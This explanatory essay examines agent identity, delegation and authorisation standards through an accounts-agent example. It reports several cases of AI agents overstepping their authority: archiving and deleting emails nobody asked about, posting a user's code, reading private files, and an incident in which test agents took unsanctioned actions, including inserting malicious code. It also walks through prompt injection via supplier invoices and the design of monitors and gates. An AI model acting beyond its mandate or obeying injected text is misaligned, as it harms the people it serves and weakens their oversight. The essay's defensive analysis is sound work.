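The US standards agency NIST is considering a project to demonstrate how identity and delegation standards apply to agents. In a February draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public for advice. Besides questions about identifying the caller, they asked how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf, how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" They also asked how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need, how to prevent prompt injection, and how to limit the damage after it happens.

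Booth and colleagues also propose tracking the provenance of users' prompts and of the data an agent reads, and using it to help decide what the agent may do. The token in the example lacks this information. With it, the payment service could detect that an account number came from an email and reject it, as the information-flow systems do. The first stage of the project would cover agents inside organisations but not external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore include the company's own two agents but not a supplier's agent that sent them invoices.

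The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST drew on them in an August 2026 post, *Back to the Future*, which takes a more conservative line. It argues that many of the difficulties with agents are ones identity specialists have dealt with for decades. People run agents under their own user accounts, share passwords with them, give them keys that last for months, grant them broad permissions, and require human approval so often that users stop reading the requests. The post recommends starting with existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and DPoP. It accepts that agents also create some new difficulties, since an agent with a broad instruction may try several unexpected routes to its goal.

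NIST's argument is strong for incidents like the 2 a.m. export, where separate identities would at least show that an agent was involved. It is weaker for the payment example, because a supplier's sentence could have caused the payment even though nobody shared a password, the final token lasted five minutes, and each program had its own identity.

Some readers raised this objection in comments under the post. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies replied with a paper, *Identity Is Not Authority*, which argues that a system should check each consequential action against recognised authority before carrying it out, and do nothing if it cannot establish that authority. Another reader observed that an agent can switch tools, delegate or find another path after it receives permission, so the work may no longer match what the person intended even though every identity is known and every authorisation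 is valid.

The two positions are compatible, because a service can't check whose authority an agent has until it knows which agent is calling. They differ over how much remains to be done once the agent is identified. The company can do what Forbes asks for an approved invoice by looking up the approval, but if the instruction is "clear the backlog", it has no record of which actions the manager authorised.

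The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a response to the concept paper, proposes adding such a record. Each agent would be tied to a real and unique person, whom services would know only by a pseudonym. Its permissions would last for one task and depend on the purpose the person had declared. Every agent in the chain would sign its delegation and could only narrow the permissions it had received. The response reports near-perfect resistance to prompt injection on standard benchmarks, because injected text can't change the declared purpose. This would help in the command case, where sending out the ledger serves no purpose the manager would have declared. But if the manager declares the purpose as "clear the backlog", the signed record is as vague as the original request.

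NIST's project is still collecting comments. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where the concept paper used "AI". The change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to change their terms. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

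### How agents get tokens for their tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to other software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's programming kits. In MCP, the agent's software is a client and each tool runs on a server.

The current version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July, makes authorisation optional. If they support it, clients and servers that communicate over the web should follow the OAuth rules, while a server that the client runs on the same machine takes its credentials from its environment. When an agent calls a protected server without a token, the server refuses the request and should list the scopes it needs. The client then opens a browser for the user to log in and approve them. The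 client receives a token for that server alone, and the server must reject any token issued for another server.

A server may need to call another service to complete a request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to pass along the token it received, so it has to obtain a separate one. This prevents a compromised email tool from reusing an agent's token at the payment service. However, these rules do not require the separate token to name the manager or the earlier agents.

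Macaroons get narrower as they pass along a chain, but an agent can also ask for more permissions on a server during a task. Suppose the accounts agent's token for the accounts server covers suppliers' details but not the ledger, and a line in an invoice leads the model to request the ledger. The server refuses and names the missing scope. A client acting for a user should then seek a new token that covers the missing scope as well as those it requested before. The manager may see only a request to let the accounts agent read the ledger. Because this looks like ordinary work, the manager may approve it without learning that a supplier's text prompted it.

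The protocol lets a server choose which scopes to require based on the arguments of a call. A payment server could therefore require a special scope for any account number that is not on file, but the company has to write that rule.

The section on confused deputies in MCP's security guidance covers a different problem. An attacker registers their own program with a server that sits in front of another service, and tries to benefit from consent the user gave to someone else's program. The server must therefore ask the user to approve each newly registered program. In the command case, the right program holds the right token, so asking again would not help.

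Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension for companies that the Model Context Protocol blog describes as stable, reduces how often users have to consent. A company's identity provider connects employees to approved servers when they first log in. This is convenient and gives the company central control, but a token may then reflect only the IT department's decision that managers can use the payment tool, and not any choice by this manager to let an agent use it.

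The July version also standardizes the names of the labels used to trace a request. According to the release notes for the Model Context Protocol (2026), one trace can now follow a tool call from the original application through the server to whatever that server calls. An investigator could use this trace to reconstruct the calls that led to a payment, but would still need the model's context to find out why the agent started them.

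### Assuming that an attacker controls the model

Dantuluri and Sundi test the standards by assuming that an attacker fully controls the model's output. They consider a system well governed only if the agent still can't exceed its delegated authority or use a stolen credential from another program, and if it leaves a record that ties its actions to a chain of delegation. They look at four threats: an agent misled into misusing authority it legitimately holds, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent.

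From these they derive eight requirements and compare them with existing standards. This is part of their assessment:

| Standard | Records the chain of delegation | Can only narrow permissions | Ties the token to its holder | Keeps tokens short-lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | partly | partly | no | yes |
| Token exchange | yes | partly | no | yes |
| SPIFFE | partly | no | yes | yes |
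| DPoP | no | no | yes | no |
| Macaroons and Biscuit | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| MCP's authorisation rules | partly | no | partly | yes |

No row has "yes" in every column. Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the parts exist, but that no standard profile combines them at each step from one agent to the next. The assessment rests on their reading of the specifications. They invite readers to question individual entries, and some are questionable. The table credits MCP with full support for short-lived tokens, but MCP's rules only recommend them. It also treats replacing keys and revoking access as outside MCP's scope, while their separate table of what software frameworks provide by default credits MCP with partial support for both.

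They also examined three frameworks for building agents, running LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None met any of the eight requirements by default, although none is presented as an authorisation system. A developer who uses one of them has to add the missing checks.

To show that the parts can work together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines of code that stands between agents and tools. At each delegation it issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving program, and it checks every tool call without consulting a model. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 if it had a shared, unrestricted token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, too little delay to justify leaving such checks out.

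The broker also blocked all four threats, but it checks only tokens and their restrictions, so it can stop a misled agent from misusing legitimate authority only when the action falls outside the delegated task. If the task allows a payment to any account, the broker will allow a payment to the thief. It also doesn't help if the accounts agent misread the invoice, because it will then restrict the payment agent to making the wrong payment.

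Tying tokens to programs also depends on the underlying identity system. The broker accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present the victim's SPIFFE identity. Dantuluri and Sundi report this dependence as an assumption of their design. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product in this area, and they have not released the broker.

### Relaying, approving and paying

A chain of tokens tracks permissions. Agents also pass each other claims, such as "the director approved this expense", and Zhu and colleagues examine how the two interact. They describe a multi-agent system by means of three separate structures:

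- The communication graph, G_C, has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can send the second a message.
- The authorisation hypergraph, G_A, lists the groups of principals whose joint signatures can approve each protected action, such as a payment.
- The execution graph, G_E, shows which agents can request each action, and whether the tool checks for proof of approval first.

An agent's place in one graph does not determine its place in another. For example, the accounts agent might pass on an approval that it has no right to sign itself, and the payment agent might request a payment that neither agent can approve.

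Zhu and colleagues' name for the smallest number of signers that an attacker must control is the authority cut. If 𝒬ₓ is the set of groups that can approve action x, the cut is the size of the smallest group:

κ(x) = min |Q|, for Q in 𝒬ₓ

Suppose the director, the manager and an outside auditor each hold a signing key, and any two of them can approve a payment. The groups that can approve a payment are {director, manager}, {director, auditor} and {manager, auditor}. Each has two members, so the cut is 2. If the company also lets the director approve payments alone, it adds the group {director}, and the cut falls to 1 even though the two-of-three rule remains. Adding agents to relay the messages does not change the cut.

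Zhu and colleagues varied one structure at a time. They first sent the same final message by different routes. Across four models and 120 tasks, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, which they had defined in advance as at least 10 percentage points. When agents could rewrite the message, the route sometimes had a large effect. Under one signing rule, switching from the first route to the fourth lowered the share of false claims that led to the action by 33.3 points with GPT-5.4 and 16.7 with Claude Sonnet 5. It raised the share by 6.7 points with Llama 4 Maverick and made no difference with Nemotron 3 Super. No large effect appeared in three or more models, so the results don't identify a route that is safer across models. They do suggest that a company should examine what each agent does to a message before considering how many agents it passes through.

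Credentials in a message changed how much the models relied on it. In the experiment where authenticated delegation made Claude and Nemotron more likely to act, the rates at which they acted on true and false claims never differed by more than 4.2 points. The models could not have told the two apart, because they saw identical text in both cases.

That experiment combined a verified identity with delegated authority. A later one, with 60 new tasks, tested a verified identity alone. Claude never chose the action, with or without the identity. Llama chose it for 98.3% of false claims in both conditions. With the identity, Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to zero for false claims and from 56.7% to zero for true ones. Metadata that conferred no authority raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%. A developer therefore can't treat a model's reaction to a credential in its context as an access check.

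The tool's check was much more dependable. It rejected every invalid proof, although Nemotron and Llama each requested the protected action in more than half of their 240 trials, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude in none. The models could notice some defects, such as an old date, but not a bad signature, which only the tool could examine. In 257 cases, the researchers followed a refusal by showing the model the true state of the approval, and the model chose a safe next step every time, such as asking for confirmation. A payment service might therefore return the current approval record with a refusal so that the agent can continue working.

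The same check offers no protection once an attacker controls enough signers. In a test with Llama, false claims never led to the action when the number of compromised signers was below the threshold, but always did when it reached the threshold. In an earlier test of the two-of-three rule, Claude rarely requested the action for either true or false claims. It did so for only 3.3% of false claims when two signers were compromised, but also for only 0.8% of true claims, so an accounts department relying on it would have made almost no legitimate payments.

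All the tasks were artificial, and different experiments used different sets of models. The main test of the authority cut used only Llama, because Claude and Nemotron had failed preliminary checks that partly measured willingness to act. The 100% figure therefore shows that a valid proof of a false claim can pass, but is not an estimate of how often agents would submit one. Zhu and colleagues also tried to follow claims through communication, approval and execution in a single experiment. They discarded the results after an audit found that agents in the middle of the chain had sent incorrectly formatted messages.

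## How far does an ambiguous instruction authorise an agent to go?

The last agent in a chain can do more than anyone asked of it, even when every signature is valid and every message is true. In the vague-request case, the accounts manager is authorised to type "clear the backlog". If the agent closes six old entries that the manager wanted to keep, the only fault is that it read the phrase more broadly than the manager meant.

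### What a request leaves out

A request in ordinary language usually names only a result. "Clear the backlog" leaves open most of what an access policy would specify:

| What a policy would state | What the manager left open |
|---|---|
| Resources | All sixty invoices, or only the approved ones |
| Operations | Paying, chasing approvals, closing entries |
| Limits | How much the agent may pay out today |
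| Recipients | Whether the agent may write to suppliers about late invoices |
| Irreversible steps | Whether any of them should wait until the manager is back |
| Stopping point | Whether invoices that arrive this afternoon count |

Even the verb is ambiguous, since clearing an invoice could mean paying it or removing it from the list.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that access-control software refuse anything that no rule expressly permits. An agent can't treat requests that way, because people leave out steps they obviously want. The manager never mentioned opening the mailbox or reading the ledger, but an agent that waited for permission to do either would get nothing done. The agent has to take some unstated steps and not others, and it can't tell which from the wording of the request.

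### How often agents overstep

The October 2026 paper *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* opens with a user who asks an agent which emails could be archived or deleted. The agent lists them, but also archives several threads and deletes a few messages. The user has lost nothing important, so the agent would pass a test that checked only for harm, but it would fail the paper's benchmark, AuthorizationBench.

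Each task in AuthorizationBench comes with a contract, A = (I, C, O). I is the user's instruction, C lists outcomes that count as completing the task, and O lists actions that would overstep it. The agent sees I but not O. A run counts as overstepping if the agent takes any action in O, even if it completes the task and does no damage. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's code on the forum from the user's account.

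The researchers began with 44 documented cases of overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks, covering areas such as office work, travel and healthcare. Each task puts some pressure on the agent, such as a vague request, an expired instruction that remains in its memory, or someone without authority describing an extra step as reasonable. In 118 tasks the pressure is a malicious text. The test environment never blocks the overstepping action, but the agent can always finish the task without it, and a simulated user answers if the agent asks a question.

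Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

| Model | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
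| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |

More reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol overstep less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstep more, and it made almost no difference overall.

Agents overstepped about as often when they failed a task (106 of 537 runs, 19.7%) as when they completed it (1,209 of 6,327 runs, 19.1%). In one failed run, a user asked Gemini for a sales target that was somewhere in the agent's own folder. Gemini searched outside that folder, read a private finance file and kept exploring until it ran out of steps.

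The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure was malicious. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a malicious text and 23.5% with ordinary pressure. This difference may arise because developers train models to resist injected commands, but it also depends on how strong the researchers made each kind of pressure. In another 91 pairs, agents overstepped about as often when doing so caused direct harm (17.9%) as when it did not (20.8%).

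The paper concludes that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. That conclusion is too strong, because every task was derived from a situation in which an agent had already overstepped. The benchmark may also undercount, since it doesn't count overstepping actions outside O. It provides better evidence about repeated runs. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 combinations, the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the sets of three, so a company that tests an agent only once on each task could miss some failures.

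The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which agents being tested at the institute took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The institute had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, and it had not told them to avoid such methods.

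### Can software verify what a user wanted?

A company might hope to catch overstepping by checking each action against the user's intent. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that no such check can be definitive. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An authorisation check takes place after an agent proposes an action and before the action has any effect.
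2. The check can ask whether the action follows the rules, and it can ask whether the user wanted the action.
3. Software can answer the question about rules exactly. A payment is either within the limit or over it, and the company can confirm the answer afterwards.
4. What the user wanted has no formal definition, and nobody can observe it, even afterwards. Users' feedback is a poor substitute, because people judge an action by how it turned out and put up with some mistakes.
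5. A check of what the user wanted can therefore only produce an estimate, and calling the result "verified" is misleading.

Bhatia and Neuman recommend reporting a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an estimate of how well the action fits the request.

The third premise holds for rules about amounts and account numbers. It is weaker for some others, such as a rule against disclosing the ledger, because software may not recognise a customer's balance in a paraphrase.

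An agent's authority depends on what a person communicated, which other people can read and judge the scope of. The fourth premise instead tests authority by what the person privately wants. Suppose the manager hopes the agent will close the old entries but asks it only to pay the approved invoices. The agent has no authority to close anything.

Two reviewers of the same run can disagree about whether an agent overstepped its instructions. To check AuthorizationBench's automated judge, a person reviewed 100 runs and agreed with it in 97 about whether the agent had overstepped. In one of the other three, a performer had asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows, and it also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The person thought this went beyond the request, while the judge treated the extra details as context. Both had the list of actions that counted as overstepping,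 which an agent at work would not have.

A check on the scope of a request can draw on more evidence than Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge, but it remains a judgement. Their conclusion still holds, and a company should not present the result of such a check as proof.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A mathematical argument seems to support the same conclusion. It relies on Rice's theorem, proved in 1951, which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Bhatia and Neuman attribute this argument to *SoK*, a survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), but write that their own claim "does not rest on that result".

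Shi and colleagues prove that no verifier can examine any given agent before it runs and always determine correctly whether it will ever break its permissions. Suppose such a verifier existed. Someone could then take any program M and build an agent instructed to ignore all outside text, simulate M, and delete the computer's files, which it is not permitted to do, if and only if M finishes. By determining whether this agent was safe, the verifier would also determine whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

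The proof applies to judging arbitrary agents before they run. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides every case, but does not prevent anyone from deciding a particular case. A company that wants to approve one payment doesn't need a method that works for every agent.

An operator can also enforce limits on its own agent without predicting what the agent will do. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider studied which security policies different mechanisms can enforce. One example is a policy that a program must never write to the part of a disk that starts the computer. Turing's result implies that no algorithm can decide in advance, for every program, whether it will comply. Checking a finite record of what a program has done is easy, because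 software only has to look for a forbidden write, so a monitor that examines each step before it happens can stop the program in time.

The same applies to the agent in the proof. If its tools block deletion of the files, the files stay safe without anyone having to find out whether M finishes. A proposed payment is also a short, finite record, so comparing its amount with the approved sum always produces an answer.

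Shi and colleagues try to extend their argument to single actions by pointing out that a harmless step, such as listing files, may prepare for a harmful one, such as deleting them. To judge the first step fully, a checker would have to predict everything the agent will do afterwards, which brings back the original problem. But a monitor can allow the listing and refuse the deletion when the agent attempts it. It can also keep a history, so that if an agent splits a £5,000 payment into ten smaller ones to stay under a limit, the monitor can check the total. It can't take back information that an earlier permitted step disclosed, so the company still has to decide which disclosures to forbid.

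Rice's theorem also assumes an exactly defined property, such as "never deletes these files". The monitor cannot enforce "never goes beyond what the manager meant" because nobody has specified which actions break that rule. This problem does not depend on Rice's theorem.

### Stating the limits outside the request

The company could specify some of those actions. Bhatia and Neuman discuss Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in 2026 for purchases by agents. It uses cryptography to tie a purchase to limits the user has approved, such as the amount, the merchant and the period. It also includes the user's open-ended instructions, but Mastercard and Google do not claim that it enforces them. Bhatia and Neuman think the engineering is sound but the name is misleading.

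The accounts manager could fill in a similar form that limits the agent to paying approved invoices, up to a total of £20,000, before five o'clock. The payment service could check these limits without a model. To save the manager time, a model could draft the form from the phrase "clear the backlog", before it reads any supplier's email, and show it to the manager for correction. The manager would then confirm one interpretation at the start, whereas MetaPermit has a model judge whether the goal is clear each time the agent proposes a call.

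Forms work well for jobs that a company does every week. An unusual job may need an operation that the form doesn't list, and filling in a form that covered every possibility would take longer than doing the job.

### Asking the user

An agent can also ask the user about gaps in an instruction as it finds them. In AuthorizationBench, agents consulted the simulated user before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs, ranging from 8.3% for Gemini to 45.6% for Claude. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked and 21.6% of those in which they didn't. After the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower in runs where the agent asked.

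The researchers do not claim that asking caused the difference, since agents may ask more often when the boundary is easier to see. Timing also matters, because in 214 of the 313 overstepping runs where the agent asked the user anything, it asked its first question only after it had already overstepped. The simulated user was also a more reliable check than most real users, since it always replied and was told to refuse every action in O, however the agent justified it. The accounts manager is at lunch, so may not reply, and might agree to a request without reading it.

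Shi and colleagues propose a formula for deciding when to ask:

SMR = (T_B × T_I) / R

The safety margin ratio (SMR) is T_B × T_I / R, where T_B measures trust in the agent's picture of the situation, T_I measures trust in its plan, and R measures how destructive the action could be. The agent acts alone if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, asks if it falls between the upper and lower thresholds, and refuses if it is below the lower one. Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 2, and the accounts agent has a T_B of 0.9 and a T_I of 0.6, which multiply to 0.54. Reminding a colleague to approve an invoice might have an R of 0.2, giving a ratio of 2.7, so the agent sends the reminder. Closing an old entry, with an R of 0.5, gives 1.08, so the agent asks. Paying an unapproved invoice, with an R of 0.9, gives 0.6, so the agent refuses.

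These decisions look sensible because I chose the numbers to make them so.

If someone had rated the risk of closing an entry at 0.25, the ratio would have been 2.16 and the agent would have closed it without asking. Bhatia and Neuman object that Shi and colleagues do not explain how to set the thresholds, and that users' feedback mostly measures what users will tolerate. They would base the thresholds mainly on whether the company can reverse the action. Reversibility is easier to judge than destructiveness, and it gives a reasonable order here: a reminder does little harm, a closed entry can be reopened if somebody notices, and money sent to the wrong party may never be recovered.

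### Approvals that people still read

The company could require the manager's approval for every consequential step. As with endorsements, an approval is safest when it covers one exact operation. The harness should build the approval request from the tool call, because a model's summary could omit the account number. The payment service should accept only the operation the manager approved.

Sixty invoices could mean sixty such requests. NIST warned in an August post that people who have to approve too much stop reading what they approve. Zhu and Cai add that requests can be too technical or arrive after the decision that mattered. For example, if the agent has already promised to pay a supplier by Friday, the manager's approval on Thursday is partly a formality.

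Research on browser warnings suggests that fatigue depends on the warning. In a 2013 field study cited by Bhatia and Neuman, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt observed more than 25 million warnings. People clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing. Approving an agent's work is a different task, so these figures do not predict how often a manager would approve a bad payment, but they are evidence against assuming that people ignore every prompt.

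The company can reduce the number of prompts without making any of them vague. Suppose 41 of the 60 invoices have approval and show no sign of duplication, nine lack approval, four look like duplicates and six are old. The agent can pay the 41 and send reminders about the nine. It can show the manager one list of the other ten, with a reason and a proposed action for each. If the manager agrees to close the six old invoices, that agreement covers only those six.

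Waiting for an answer can also do harm. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, an agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat and must then send the user's documents to a letting agency. The agency's agent demands a full bank history and biometric identification, which the user never agreed to share. A security monitor stops the process, and the user loses the deposit and the flat. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the monitor should first have shown the user what was complete, what was pending and what could not be undone, so the user could choose which loss to accept. They also propose that a permission to spend money should include instructions for reversing the transaction where possible. They suspect that easy reversals would tempt developers to let agents guess more often, but nobody has measured this.

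### How human assistants manage

Human assistants also work from vague instructions, and companies don't usually ask them for a formal policy. A new clerk told to "clear the backlog" would pay the approved invoices and probably ask about the rest. If people can work this way, perhaps agents need only better judgement.

People, however, can rely on law as well as judgement. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* quotes the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, a summary of US law, which defines an agent as someone who acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". Under the Restatement, an agent's authority extends to acts that the principal's words imply, and to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's goal, as the agent reasonably understands it. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the circumstances the agent knows about.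 A clerk would clearly have authority to pay an approved invoice, but probably not to close a disputed entry while the manager is at lunch, because a reasonable clerk would see that the question could wait an hour.

Much of what the law calls reasonable depends on custom. A clerk learns, for example, that one manager never writes off a debt without a phone call and that the director wants to hear about anything over £10,000. A company can write these customs down for an agent or let it remember them, but memory can mislead. One of the pressures in AuthorizationBench is an old instruction that still seems to apply after circumstances have changed.

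The law also gives the clerk a reason to be careful, because someone who exceeds their authority may have to compensate their employer and may lose their job. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so an accounts agent has no legal obligations to anyone. If the agent closes the wrong entries, the company has to sort out the loss with the supplier, and any claim the company has is against the people who built or sold the software. Those people never heard the manager's request, and their contract with the company may not specify what "clear the backlog" should include.

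## What can be assured about such a system, and on what evidence?

The company's finance director will want good reasons to trust an agent before letting it make payments, because the company may have to absorb the loss from the agent's mistakes. Security engineers call these reasons assurance. Assurance requires a claim specific enough to be disproved, a boundary around the parts of the system it covers, an argument that those parts make the claim true, and evidence for each step of the argument. "The agent is secure" is too vague, because nobody could tell what would disprove it.

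Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards, follows this pattern. The developer writes a security target, which defines the exact product, the threats it must counter, the functions that counter them, and the assumptions about its surroundings. An independent laboratory then examines the product. On the traditional scale, the examination ranges from level 1, a check that the functions work as described, to level 7, which requires a formally verified design. A higher level means a more thorough examination, so a product can reach a high level even if the claim being examined is very modest.

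An assurance case is more flexible because the writer can break any claim into smaller ones and attach evidence and assumptions to each. Engineers have long used similar documents to argue that railways and nuclear plants are safe. The format helps a reader find the weakest step in the argument, though it doesn't make weak evidence stronger.

The assurance argument for an agent depends heavily on where the company draws the system boundary. If the boundary includes the model, the argument must cover how the model interprets everything it reads.

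### The model as a reference monitor

In an agent with no other checks, the model effectively determines which accesses go ahead. Anderson assigned that function to a reference monitor and set three requirements for it.

Nobody should be able to tamper with the monitor. A model fails this requirement because the rules it applies depend on its context as well as its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Ye and colleagues found that text in the context can register as a user's request if it is written in the right style. A supplier can't change the weights by sending an invoice, but the text of the invoice could change which rules the model follows.

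The monitor should also check every access. Ordinary code can send each proposed tool call to a reviewing model and wait for its answer, but someone who steals the agent's credential could call the payment service directly. The reviewing model can check every access only if other software controls every route to the service.

Finally, the monitor should be small enough to analyse completely, and no large language model is. An analyst also needs a specification to verify a program against, and nobody has specified the correct interpretation of every possible email. Testing is a poor substitute when the same input can produce different outputs, as it did in the tests of MetaPermit.

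### A gate outside the model

Suppose the company instead puts a small program, called a gate, between the agent and the bank. The agent submits only an invoice number. The gate looks up the approval, the amount and the supplier's account on file, then pays the invoice or rejects it.

The gate never reads the invoice, so a supplier's wording can't affect it. An attacker would have to break into the gate's server or change the records it relies on. The access matrix prevents the agent from approving invoices or changing bank details, and the company must also keep the agent from editing the gate's code.

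The gate is sure to check every payment only if the bank accepts instructions from nowhere else. If the agent can also open the bank's website in a browser, or if somebody uploads payment files by hand, payments can bypass the gate.

The gate's own code might fit on a page, and an analyst could test every combination of conditions in it. But the gate depends on a much larger database, operating system and login service. These have flaws, but engineers know how to test and repair them, and none of them should change its rules because of a sentence in an invoice.

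### An assurance case for the accounts agent

The gate can support the claim that no payment leaves without a valid approval record. A record is valid if the manager or director created it while logged in, it covers this invoice and at least this amount, nobody has withdrawn it, and no earlier payment has used it. The argument has four steps:

| Step | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gate can instruct the bank | The bank's list of accepted credentials, and failed attempts to pay by other routes | Nobody has stolen the gate's credential |
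| The gate pays only when it finds a valid approval | Code review, and tests of every combination of conditions | The database and operating system work correctly |
| Only the manager or director can create an approval | Access settings, and failed attempts from the agent's account | Nobody has taken over either person's login |
| Each approval pays only once | Tests with repeated and simultaneous requests | The bank reports correctly whether a payment went through |

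Zhou and Zhang describe a task that allows one purchase, which an agent delegates to two others. Each stays within its own limit of one item, but together they can buy two. A request that times out may still have succeeded, so repeating it could result in a second payment. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking and reserving the remaining allowance in one indivisible operation, and giving each purchase an identifier that stays the same across retries. They warn that an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting or rewording its request, so the new attempt no longer matches the old one. The gate can avoid this by taking the identifier from the approval record instead of from the agent.

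The director may care more about a second claim, that every payment reflects what an entitled person asked for. This claim needs everything in the first table and more:

| Further step | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The approver understood the payment | The approval screen shows the payee, account and amount | The approver read it, and the invoice was honest |
| The agent acted on any later order from someone entitled | Tests with genuine and forged emails | The model interprets new emails as well as it did the test emails |
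| No outsider's text made a choice reserved for someone else | Data labels, attack tests and estimates of influence | The labels are complete, and real attackers are no better than the testers |
| The agent did not read the request too broadly | Reviewers' judgements of sample runs | Real requests resemble the samples |

Suppose the director emails an order to hold an invoice that the manager has already approved. If the agent overlooks the email and submits the invoice, the gate will find a valid approval and pay, so the second claim will be false even though the first is still true. The company can reduce this risk by having the director record holds in the accounts system, where the gate can check for them. Requiring two approvers would raise the authority cut, the number of signers an attacker must control, from one to two, but it would not help with a hold that the agent missed.

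European payment rules show how to tie a person's approval to an exact payment. Standards under the EU's second Payment Services Directive require "dynamic linking" for many online payments. The payer sees the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that pair. Dedicated corporate payment systems can qualify for an exemption, so the rule might not cover the accounts agent. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check that the payee's name matches the account before sending a transfer in euros. A mismatch warning could expose the thief in the account-number case if a person or the gate acts on it.

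Neither claim covers the ledger or the closing of old entries, since these are not payments. The company would need separate claims for them, and the ledger claim would be harder to support because software may not recognise a paraphrase.

### Security controls for the four cases

Many organisations choose their safeguards from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Five of its controls bear directly on the accounts agent:

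| Control | Command | Account number | Genuine email | Vague request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access enforcement (AC-3) | Allows it, since the agent may read the ledger and send email | Blocks any account not on file, if the gate checks | Allows the hold, whoever asked for it | Blocks payment of unapproved invoices |
| Information flow enforcement (AC-4) | Blocks the ledger file but may miss a paraphrase | Blocks a number labelled as coming from an email | Blocks the order too, unless a rule admits the director's email | No help, since the request is trusted |
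| Least privilege (AC-6) | Helps if the agent can send only templates | Prevents it if the agent can submit only an invoice number | No help, since the agent needs permission to hold payments | Prevents closures if the agent cannot close entries |
| Input validation (SI-10) | No help, since a valid invoice can contain the line | Checks the number's format but not whose it is | Cannot distinguish the director's words from an impostor's | No help, since the request is valid |
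| Non-repudiation (AU-10) | Proves that the agent sent the ledger but not why | Proves who approved the invoice but not who chose the account | Proves who gave the order, if the director signed it | Proves what the manager typed but not what it covered |

The controls are most useful in the account-number case, where a company can write an exact rule. They are weakest in the genuine-email case, where most of them either allow a hold without establishing who requested it or block it. Non-repudiation comes closest to attribution because it requires evidence that a person, or a process acting on that person's behalf, performed an action. With an agent, however, the dispute may be about whether it was acting on that person's behalf.

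SP 800-53 also has a control called Reference Monitor (AC-25), which repeats Anderson's three requirements. NIST does not include it in any of its baselines, the sets of controls it recommends as starting points.

NIST is also writing overlays, which select and adapt controls for particular kinds of AI system. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and became COSIS on 20 October 2026, under the executive order that replaced "AI" with "SI" in federal language. Its web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among five proposed use cases. As of that October update, the page offered no overlay for either.

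An agent overlay may take some time. In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) put the agent volume last in a series of five reports and planned to finish all five in 2027, if resources allowed. It intended to publish drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026, but the October page still links only to the outline, which covers predictive AI (such as systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants).

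The outline's proposed controls include access enforcement, least privilege and input validation, but not information flow enforcement or non-repudiation. NIST describes the list as incomplete and assumes organisations already apply its moderate baseline. That baseline includes information flow enforcement but not non-repudiation, which NIST reserves for high-impact systems. An agent overlay built on the same baseline would therefore have to add non-repudiation.

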